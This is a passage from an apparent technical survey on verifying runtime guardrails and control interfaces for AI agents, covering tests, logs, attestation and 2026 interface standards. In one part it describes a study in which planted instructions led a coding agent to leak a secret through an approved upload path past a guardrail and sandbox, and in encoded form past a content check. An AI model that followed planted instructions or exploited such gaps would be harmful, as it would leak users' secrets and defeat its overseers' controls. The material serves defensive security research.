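A *conformance suite*, a set of inputs with outcomes fixed in advance, can show that a program departs from its specification, as CONTINUITY's 2,560 simulated attacks did for its weaker configurations. Replaying recorded decisions is a similar test. Sankar and colleagues evaluated LEANGUARD's logs a second time and got the same verdict in all 7,720 cases. This is good evidence that the logs contain everything the decisions depended on, though a wrong fact in the logs would produce the same wrong verdict twice.

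A test suite's definition of success can come from the system under test. In τ²-bench episodes, forbidden calls took effect in 2.0% of cases without a guardrail, 1.6% with ToolSafe, 2.6% with Progent and 0.0% with LEANGUARD. "Forbidden" means forbidden by LEANGUARD's own rules, so its 0.0% rate follows from the design, as Sankar and colleagues acknowledge. The rates with ToolSafe and Progent did not differ significantly from the rate without a guardrail.

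The specification may also differ from the application it describes. Shivakumar and colleagues modelled a change in Dyad, an open-source app builder that raised its agent's quota of free messages from five to ten. In 4,272 replays, two versions of their monitor agreed with separately written equations. The team then ran Dyad's own quota functions and found that Dyad restores quota when a message fails and resets it after a period of time. Their model does neither, so the result holds only for successful messages within one such period.

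*Fault injection* means breaking something on purpose to find out whether the checks notice, as Khan did when he planted five errors in SoundGate. Shivakumar and colleagues applied the idea to policies and made 67 systematic alterations:

| Result of the alteration | Number |
|---|---|
| The policy allowed something forbidden | 5 |
| The policy lost useful behaviour | 22 |
| Both | 2 |
| The analysis gave the same verdicts as before | 31 |
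| The software rejected the policy as malformed | 7 |

The alterations behind the 31 unchanged verdicts may still have done harm. The analysis checked whether at least one forbidden sequence and at least one useful one existed, so a policy could lose a useful sequence and keep its verdict because another remained.

The most useful fault to inject when testing complete mediation is an attempt to cause the effect by another route, as when the shop's test script tries to contact the payment provider. A developer can check the facts a monitor receives by comparing them with what really happened, as Sistla and colleagues did with the actions Tether inferred.

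*Ablation* means removing or adding one component at a time to find out what each contributes. It is especially useful when several defences are used together, because the combination can be weaker than one of them alone.

### When a guardrail and a sandbox are combined

For example, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tests a coding agent that works on small repositories in which an attacker can plant instructions. The agent may read a secret but must not send it anywhere. Some of its legitimate tasks require uploading a status report to an approved service.

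The two researchers combined three components. A guardrail inspects each proposed call, including its destination. The tools run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection. A *mediator* outside the sandbox sends the requests that the guardrail approves. Their main experiments consisted of 110 runs on a small set of tasks and 300 on a larger set.

With the sandbox alone, no attack caused any observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the small set and 12 of 24 in the large one, because it couldn't upload anything. Adding the guardrail and the mediator made uploads work again, but also let the agent send the secret to the approved service. The guardrail checked the request's destination but not its contents, and the mediator delivered it on a path that the sandbox didn't control.

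A further check compared outgoing text with known secrets. The agent then completed all harmless tasks, but two attacks in the larger set still succeeded because the secret left in a form the check didn't recognise. Singh and Srinivasa found a similar pattern with two existing products, the guardrail SafeAgents and the sandbox OpenShell. The sandbox stopped the tested attacks that the guardrail had missed, and the mediator delivered secrets again.

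Specifying what the agent could send worked better than specifying what it couldn't. A rule that allowed only the exact approved report blocked both test attacks, but it also blocked two harmless reports with different formatting. A revised rule that ignored these formatting differences allowed both harmless reports and still blocked both attacks, though this test had only four runs.

Singh and Srinivasa measured success from saved files and from the requests that their test servers received, not from the defences' own logs. A log entry can record a blocked call even though the same data arrived by another route. Their study also illustrates several ways in which a careful measurement can mislead:

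- **The detector can miss harm.** In a separate set of 72 runs, the detector they had fixed in advance overlooked three disclosures. They found these later by decoding the saved requests, which would have been impossible had they kept only the scores.
- **Equal scores can hide different failures.** Two configurations completed the same number of harmless tasks but refused different ones.
- **Missing scores can bias a result.** In the test with SafeAgents and OpenShell, 12 of 80 runs had no valid score because the guardrail's judging model failed.

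The small number of attacks also limits what can be concluded when none succeed. The larger set contained 18 different attacks, each run twice. They weren't a random sample of all attacks, since the researchers wrote the tasks themselves and had worked with them before. Even if they had been, zero successes in 18 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence. The study also used only one model, and no attacker adapted to the defences. It therefore provides solid counterexamples to the idea that adding a defence always helps, but no estimate of how well any of these configurations would resist attacks in use.

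### What signed and chained logs establish

Even a thorough test is about the version that somebody tested. To learn what happened afterwards, an auditor needs records from the running system. In a *chained log*, each entry *e*ᵢ comes with a digital fingerprint that also covers the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *H* is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. If the shop changes entry 5, it changes *h*₅ and every fingerprint after it. An auditor who received *h*₁₀₀ last week can therefore detect any later change to the first 100 entries. If no outsider has a copy, the shop can rewrite the log and calculate a new chain. A signature adds that someone with the signing key produced the entry.

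Neither technique guarantees that an entry is true or that the log is complete. If a script pays a refund without going through the refund service, the chain contains no gap, because the service never wrote an entry. If the service records 40 euros and the provider pays 45, the signature on the entry is still valid. The shop can detect both problems by comparing its log with the provider's records.

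The point at which software records a call determines what the record omits. Singh and Srinivasa captured 2,105 calls to their model, but the client program could send each request up to three times within a single recorded call, so the record would not show retries that eventually succeeded. They describe their captures as local observations that rely on trusted recording software, not as hardware attestation.

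If a log includes the policy version and the facts behind each verdict, an auditor can recompute the verdicts, as Sankar and colleagues did, and find any that the policy doesn't support.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A signed log wouldn't expose the dishonest developer in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents*, who runs an altered guardrail, because she would sign the log herself. *Remote attestation* replaces the developer's signature with one from the hardware. The guardrail runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including its administrator. A typical procedure has four steps:

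1. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program as it loads.
2. The verifier sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the number with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version she has reviewed.

This attestation shows that the reviewed program was loaded on genuine hardware, if the manufacturer is honest and the isolation works. To link the attestation to a particular refund, the program can create a signing key inside the isolated environment, include the public key in the attested statement, and sign every verdict. The fingerprint or the signed verdict must also cover the policy, because otherwise the shop could run the genuine program with rules that allow everything.

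Attestation identifies the code that is running but doesn't detect weaknesses in it. In the companion paper, Dongol also analyses programs split between an isolated environment and the untrusted computer around it, and models three such weaknesses, two of which other researchers had already reported. One sample program accepted a session reference from the untrusted computer, which let that computer choose the key that encrypted the user's data. On Secret Network, which runs confidential contracts in isolated environments, a computer's operator could simulate a transfer without completing it and learn whether the sender had enough money. In the third case, which is hypothetical, a one-time password generator could issue the same password twice if it stored its counter outside the isolated environment.

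The shop's refund service closely resembles the password generator. If the service runs in an isolated environment but keeps its ledger on an ordinary disk, someone who controls the disk can restore the morning's copy, and the service will allow another 100 euros in refunds. Attestation also doesn't establish that refunds go through the service. If the provider accepted only refunds signed with the attested program's key, other programs could no longer send refunds on their own.

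### Methods and what they establish

The table arranges the methods in the order of the verifier's four questions. It includes the calibrated thresholds for fallible judges as statistical certificates.

| Question | Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Human review | The rules match the intention, as far as the reviewers can tell | Requirements that nobody thought of |
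| Policy | Certificate for a revision | The new policy admits every sequence of calls that the old one admitted | Whether it also admits forbidden ones |
| Policy | Bounded search | No violation occurs in the model up to a given length | Longer sequences and tool results outside the model |
| Policy | Comparison with a reference agent | Injections add no leaks or actions beyond those the plan already makes possible | Faults in the plan, and agents without a fixed plan |
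| Decision code | Machine-checked proof | The verdict follows the policy for every input the proof covers | The policy, the facts and mediation |
| Decision code | Conformance suite or replay | The program matches its specification on the tested inputs | Other inputs and errors in the specification |
| Decision code | Statistical certificate | A judge's average miss rate stays within a bound for inputs like those in the sample | Inputs that an attacker has changed |
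| Deployment | Fault injection | The checks detect the planted faults | Faults that nobody planted |
| Deployment | Ablation | What each component contributes in the tested cases | Other attacks and other combinations |
| Deployment | Comparison with outside records | Which effects occurred at that service | Effects elsewhere |
| Running version | Signed and chained log | Who signed the entries, and that nobody changed them after an outsider received the fingerprint | Whether the entries are true and complete |
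| Running version | Hardware attestation | This code was loaded on genuine hardware | Whether the code is adequate and every effect passes through it |

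## What interfaces must expose

For most of the systems described so far, a single team built and tested the whole system. The shop may instead get its harness from one company, its guardrail from another and its payments from a third. The guardrail can then use only the information the harness sends it, so the interface between them limits which guarantees anyone can state.

The argument about two situations that a checker cannot tell apart also shows what an interface must expose. If two situations call for different behaviour but produce the same messages, the interface lacks a field that distinguishes them.

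### Eight requirements

1. **Fixed arguments with an identifier.** Like SoundGate's keys, a call's identifier has to stay the same when the harness retries the call and differ for a second refund with the same arguments. The harness must also freeze the arguments before the check, so that the tool runs with the values that the check approved.
2. **A versioned snapshot of state.** An "allow" looks the same whether the check read the day's total before or after the latest refund. The input should include the version of every record that the verdict depends on.
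3. **Origin labels.** The same account number can come from the customer record or from an e-mail. Each argument needs a label for its origin, and so does the decision to make the call.
4. **Declared gaps.** A history with one refund can mean that there was only one, or that the harness left out the others. The harness has to report what it omitted, such as older messages, other sessions or the calls of a sub-agent.
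5. **Verdicts for "hold" and "error".** If a check can only allow or deny, the harness can't distinguish a forbidden refund from one that the check couldn't evaluate because the ledger was down.
6. **A single-use permit.** A program could reuse a plain "allow" for another refund. The component that commits the effect therefore needs a permit for one exact call, as in AID-Guard.
7. **An outcome report.** The tool has to report whether the provider accepted the refund, declined it or left the outcome unknown, and how much money moved.
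8. **A list of covered effects and failure behaviour.** If the guardrail receives no message about a script, either no script ran or the harness has no hook for scripts. A machine-readable list lets another program find out which effects pass through the check, and what happens to a call if the check fails.

A field can still contain a false value, so each one also needs a trustworthy source.

### Four proposals from 2026

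Two of the current proposals share the abbreviation ACS and have almost the same name. The *Agent Control Standard* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, defines how agent platforms offer hooks and how safety policies use them. According to the news site Forkast, the security company Zenity originally developed the standard, which came under OWASP in September 2026. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is the policy layer of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which is in public preview.

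*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) lists requirements for a complete security product, six mandatory and three recommended, and gives a test for each. It doesn't yet define a message format, so two products that meet the requirements could still be unable to exchange messages.

Version 0.1 of AARTS, from the security company Gen Digital, has 19 hook points. At the one before a tool call, the checking program receives the action, its arguments and the context that led to it. Others cover events such as loading a plugin or connecting to a tool server.

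### What the check receives

OWASP's *Supported hooks* documents the messages of an interface called AOS, apparently the forerunner of the Agent Control Standard. Before a tool call, the harness sends the guardrail the tool's identifier, the arguments and an identifier for this execution. It also sends the agent's name, instructions and version, the session, the time and the agent's stated reason for the call. The message about the result repeats the execution identifier, so the guardrail can match the result to the call.

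The example messages contain nothing about the shop's ledger, so the guardrail would have to look up the day's total itself. The advantage is that it then doesn't have to trust the harness for the figure. The stated reason comes from the model, so it can help an investigator but shouldn't be used to authorise anything. The Agent Control Standard has an optional profile that records the origin of values in individual fields.

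Microsoft's runtime looks up nothing and remembers nothing between calls. According to Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the *host*, meaning the software that calls the runtime, must send a complete snapshot each time. In Microsoft's input format, a shortened request for the kettle refund could look like this:

```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
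    "kind": "tool_args",
    "value": {"order": "812", "amount": 40, "account": "card-7"}
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "tool_call": {"id": "t1", "name": "refund"},
    "refunded_today": 30,
    "ledger_version": 118
  },
  "tool": {"name": "refund", "security_labels": ["payment"]}
}
```

The shop chose the fields `refunded_today` and `ledger_version` itself. The format allows them but doesn't make the host include them or keep them correct. The same applies to provenance. The host tracks where data came from and puts the labels in the snapshot, while a configuration file, the *manifest*, lists the labels and clearance of each tool.

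In this design, the same manifest, snapshot, mode and classifier results always give the same verdict. But if the host leaves out this morning's 70 euros, the runtime will allow the refund every time.

AARM instead requires the security product to collect context itself. The product must record the earlier actions in the session, the sensitivity of the data the agent has read and, where available, the user's original request. Data without a classification counts as highly sensitive. The sensitivity labels don't show who wrote the data. Errico regards tracking data through a model's context as an open problem. The requirement also covers only one session, which is too narrow for the shop's daily limit.

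AARM's definition of an action has another gap:

*a* = (*t*, *op*, *p*, *id*, *ctx*, *ts*).

These are the tool, the operation, its parameters, the identities of the people and programs involved, the session context and the time. If the harness retries a refund, only the context and the time change. The same is true of a legitimate second refund, so the product cannot use the definition to tell a retry from a new refund.

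AARM goes further than the others on declared gaps. It requires a product to suspend a call if a rule refers to a context field that has no value yet. This would suspend a refund if the refund total were missing, but not if the total wrongly covered only the current chat, because the field would still have a value.

AARM also recommends measuring how far an action has drifted from the user's request *r*₀:

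*d*(*r*₀, *a*ₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(*r*₀), embed(*a*ₙ)).

Embedding a text turns it into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing the lists gives a similarity score, which might reveal that an agent has moved from sales figures to personnel files. Refunds of 40 and 400 euros would probably get almost the same score, so the score can't replace a limit on the amount.

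### Which verdicts are possible

The four proposals use different words for similar verdicts. The verdict names for OWASP's standard come from Pillar Security, which took part in version 0.1.0.

| Meaning | OWASP, 0.1.0 | Microsoft, 0.3.1-beta | AARM, 1.0 | AARTS, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the call run | Permit | Allow, warn | Allow | Allow |
| Block it | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Run a changed version | Modify | Transform | Modify | None |
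| Ask a person | Ask | Escalate | Step up | Ask |
| Suspend it | Defer | None | Defer | None |

The list for OWASP's standard isn't entirely settled. 01net's press release, *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, gives only "allow", "deny" and "modify".

None of the proposals has a separate verdict for an error. Microsoft's runtime returns "deny" with a reason that starts with `runtime_error:`, a prefix that policies may not use. The harness can therefore tell a broken check from a forbidden refund, which meets the fifth requirement.

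AARM is inconsistent about whether a call may go through without a policy evaluation. Its first requirement forbids any mode that allows this, but its description of products built into an agent's code lets the developer choose between failing closed and failing open, and merely recommends failing closed. A buyer should ask which rule a conforming product follows.

The difference between asking a person and suspending a call matters when the ledger is down, because the shop needs data rather than an opinion. In AARM, a suspended call waits for further information and is denied if time runs out. Calls that need its output must also wait, but Errico recommends letting independent calls proceed. The shop's e-mail promising the money would then go out while the refund was still suspended, because the e-mail doesn't use the refund's output. Calls that make sense only if the suspended call succeeds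 should wait too, although they are harder for software to recognise.

An approval request also needs a clear result. OpenClaw reports one of five results to the hook that requested approval: allowed once, allowed always, denied, timed out or cancelled. The hook can therefore tell whether a manager refused or never answered.

When several hooks examine the same call, the interface must also specify how their verdicts combine. In Dapr's agent framework, the first verdict other than "proceed" takes effect and the remaining hooks don't run, so a hook that only reformats an amount prevents a later hook from enforcing the refund limit. In OpenClaw, a lower-priority hook can still block a call after a higher-priority hook has requested approval. The same two-hook policy could therefore be safe in OpenClaw but unsafe in Dapr, depending on the order in which the developer registered the hooks.

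### What the host must do

A verdict only helps if the host enforces it. Microsoft's documentation requires the host to block a denied action, use the changed version after a "transform", and send an escalated action to an approval service, or block it if no such service exists.

Customers of a hosted agent such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot control neither its code nor its network. Errico sets out what the vendor of such an agent must do. The vendor must query the customer's policy service before every tool call and wait for the answer, so a hook that runs in the background while the tool starts doesn't count. The vendor must also let the customer choose to block tool calls when the policy service doesn't answer, and must export a record of each action.

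Errico argues that a vendor who lets customers add tools should also let them add restrictions, just as browsers accept both new features and content blockers. But customers can't check from outside whether the vendor calls the hook on every path. They can compare the exported records with what happened at services they control, which would reveal some omissions.

### Outcomes and coverage

After a tool call, the AOS message contains the tool's outputs and a field, `isError`, that is either true or false. Neither value fits a refund whose outcome is unknown. Anthropic's hooks for Claude Code also distinguish only between successful and failed calls, with a separate event for each.

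AARM's signed records must include the execution result and, if the action failed, details of the error. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026), a shorter web version of the specification, omits the outcome from its minimum list of record contents. A record that met only this minimum would show what the product decided but not what happened next.

IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a draft on instructions that constrain an agent, may offer a more precise vocabulary. It separates three facts, each of which can be true without the next. If a manager stops all refunds, the first would be that the refund service received her instruction, the second that the service then blocked refunds, and the third that the provider's records show no further payments. The draft doesn't define a new record format, and its September version expires in March 2027 unless someone updates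 it.

Existing interfaces describe coverage by listing components. Microsoft's manifest names tools and the points at which the host consults a policy. The Agent Control Standard includes an inventory of an agent's parts, which the host can update as they change. But a list of tools doesn't show what effects they can have. For example, an inventory with `refund` and `run_script` doesn't show that both might be able to move money.

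Some exceptions appear only in documentation written for people. According to Anthropic's documentation, calls to a tool named `EndConversation` skip the hooks that run before and after tool calls. This exception is probably harmless, but a program that compares a guarantee with an installation can't find it without a machine-readable entry. Coverage also depends on configuration, because a developer can restrict a hook to certain tools or commands.

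Failure behaviour is easier to declare. A sample hook in Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, which describes an agent for operating cloud systems, sets a 30-second time limit and `failMode: block`. Google's hooks for agents in the Gemini API have a similar time-limit setting. A program can read such settings and reject an installation in which the hook for refunds fails open.

### Where the specifications stand

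The table compares the proposals with the eight requirements. The OWASP column combines the AOS messages with what is public about version 0.1.0, and the AARM column covers the nine requirements in Errico's paper. A dash means that the descriptions discussed above don't settle the point, though the full standard may still include the field.

| Requirement | OWASP, AOS and 0.1.0 | Microsoft, 0.3.1-beta | AARM, 1.0 |
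|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arguments with an identifier | Identifier specified | Left to the host | Arguments specified, identifier absent |
| Versioned snapshot | – | Left to the host | Session context specified, record versions absent |
| Origin labels | Specified in an optional profile | Field specified, labels left to the host | Sensitivity specified, origin absent |
| Declared gaps | – | – | Specified for empty fields that a rule uses |
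| Hold and error | Hold specified | Specified | Hold specified, error absent |
| Single-use permit | – | Enforcement left to the host | Absent |
| Outcome report | Specified, with an error flag | Hook for results specified | Specified, "unknown" absent |
| Coverage and failure behaviour | Inventory specified | Tools and failing closed specified, other routes left to the host | List absent |

AARM recommends something related to a permit, a short-lived credential for one kind of operation. A five-minute credential for refunds reduces the damage from a mistake, but a faulty program could use it for several refunds before it expires.

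### A guarantee statement for the refund tool

With these fields, the shop could publish its guarantee in a form that programs can read. The last column shows how much of each entry today's interfaces can supply.

| Field | Entry for the refund tool | Available today? |
|---|---|---|
| `effect` | Card refunds that the agent starts and the provider accepts | No, interfaces list tools |
| `property` | At most 100 euros per customer and ledger day, only to the card on file | Yes, as a policy |
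| `policy` | Version 12 and its fingerprint | Yes, in the manifest's free-form metadata |
| `facts` | The day's total with reservations and the card on file, each with a record version | Yes, if the host adds them |
| `origins` | Order number from the logged-in customer, amount and account from the shop's records | A place for labels exists, but the host must track them |
| `gaps` | The check doesn't receive the conversation | No common field |
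| `verdicts` | Allow, deny, hold, error | Yes |
| `on_failure` | Block new refunds and keep existing reservations | Blocking yes, reservations no |
| `permit` | One refund, valid for 60 seconds | No common field |
| `outcomes` | Accepted, declined or unknown, with the amount and the provider's reference | Accepted and declined only |
| `routes` | Only the refund service holds the provider's key | No |
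| `excluded` | Vouchers, replacement goods, refunds by staff and promises in messages | No common field |
| `evidence` | Fingerprints of the proof, the test results and the tested program | Partly, in an optional field of Microsoft's verdicts |

The `routes` field is the only one a hook can never fill, because it concerns refunds that don't reach the hook. The shop has to fill it in by checking who holds the key and testing other connections.

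AARM's own interception test doesn't replace this. The tester sets a rule that denies an action, submits a matching call, and confirms that the call doesn't run and that the product records the denial. This shows that the product can block calls it receives, but the result would be the same in an installation where scripts could reach the payment provider directly.

A program could check each new tool against the statement. If the tool's description lists "card refund" among its possible effects but the tool doesn't use the refund service, the harness would refuse to start until someone removed the conflict. Without an `effect` field in both the statement and the tool's description, a person has to notice the conflict.

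### What richer interfaces cost

One objection is that more fields mean more software to trust. Labels require a program that tracks where data came from, and snapshots require one that collects facts. Microsoft keeps its decision program small by leaving both tasks to the host, but the guarantee still depends on the host doing them correctly. Microsoft tests that its libraries for different programming languages return the same verdict for the same snapshot, and therefore says that controls still apply when an agent moves to another host. This is true only if both hosts build the same snapshot, which the tests don't check.

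Some of this dependence exists without the new fields. A refund check has always needed a correct ledger, and a `facts` entry only makes that dependence visible. Model-based classifiers and adapters that translate between formats do add new dependencies, so a shop that needs only a ledger lookup should leave them out.

Privacy conflicts with auditing. AARM's records must contain the context accumulated by the time of each decision, which for a support agent can include complaints and addresses. Microsoft's telemetry omits tool arguments, model output and personal data by default. An outsider with only this telemetry can see that a policy denied a call but can't recompute the verdict.

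The shop could keep the full snapshot under its own access rules and send outsiders only a fingerprint of it. In a dispute, the shop would show the auditor the snapshot, and she would check that the fingerprint matched. Because an amount under 100 euros is easy to guess, someone could compute the fingerprints of all likely snapshots and find the right one. The shop therefore has to add a long random value to each snapshot before computing its fingerprint, and store that value with the snapshot.

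Speed depends on what the check does. Fernandez (2026) measured a median decision time of less than one microsecond in his own implementation of *Agent Control Protocol*, another proposed standard. Errico estimates that fixed rules take less than a millisecond and that computing the distance from the user's request may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but leaves the measurements to future work. Permits add database writes and further checks, which can take seconds, as in AID-Guard. That delay is acceptable for a refund, but not for each of the hundreds of files a programming agent may read. The interface should therefore let a policy require fields that depend on slow checks only for effects that need them.

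The proposals could also fix a design too early. All were published as specifications less than a year ago, and Microsoft warns that its interfaces may change. In *AARM*, the Cloud Security Alliance describes the specification as one step and admits to not having all the answers. Forkast reports that three bodies are writing rules for agents without formal coordination. But Errico sees the same situation as a reason for setting common requirements before each vendor has its own incompatible version.

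Developers can reduce the risk by agreeing on what a few fields mean and leaving room for others. New information is usually safe to add, because an older program can ignore a label it doesn't recognise if its rules don't need it. New verdicts, such as "defer", are more dangerous, so the standard has to require from its first version that a harness block the call when it doesn't recognise the verdict.

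### What only the tool provider can add

A harness loses control of a refund once it has sent the request. Whatever happens between that moment and the payment depends on the payment provider, and no field in a hook can change it. The provider would have to offer the following:

- **Conditions at the commit point.** The shop sends "refund 40 euros only if nobody has refunded this order yet", and the provider tests the condition in the transaction that moves the money.
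- **Restricted keys.** A key that can only return money to the card used for the original purchase limits the damage even if a script obtains it.
- **Recognition of repeated requests.** The provider supports idempotency keys.
- **A final answer.** The shop can ask what happened to a request and can close one that is still open, after which the provider will never accept it.
- **A complete list of effects.** The description of the refund function mentions that it also returns postage or sends the customer a message, and until when each effect can be cancelled.

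The shop could build some of this into its refund service, but only for events in its own systems. The service could refuse a second refund requested through it, but not one that an employee starts on the provider's website at the same moment. A condition enforced by the provider would stop whichever of the two came second.

Errico recommends that companies whose agent vendor offers no hooks place checks at the tools they control. These checks protect a company's own order database, for example. They don't help with a payment provider that accepts any request with a valid key, unless the company keeps that key in a service of its own.
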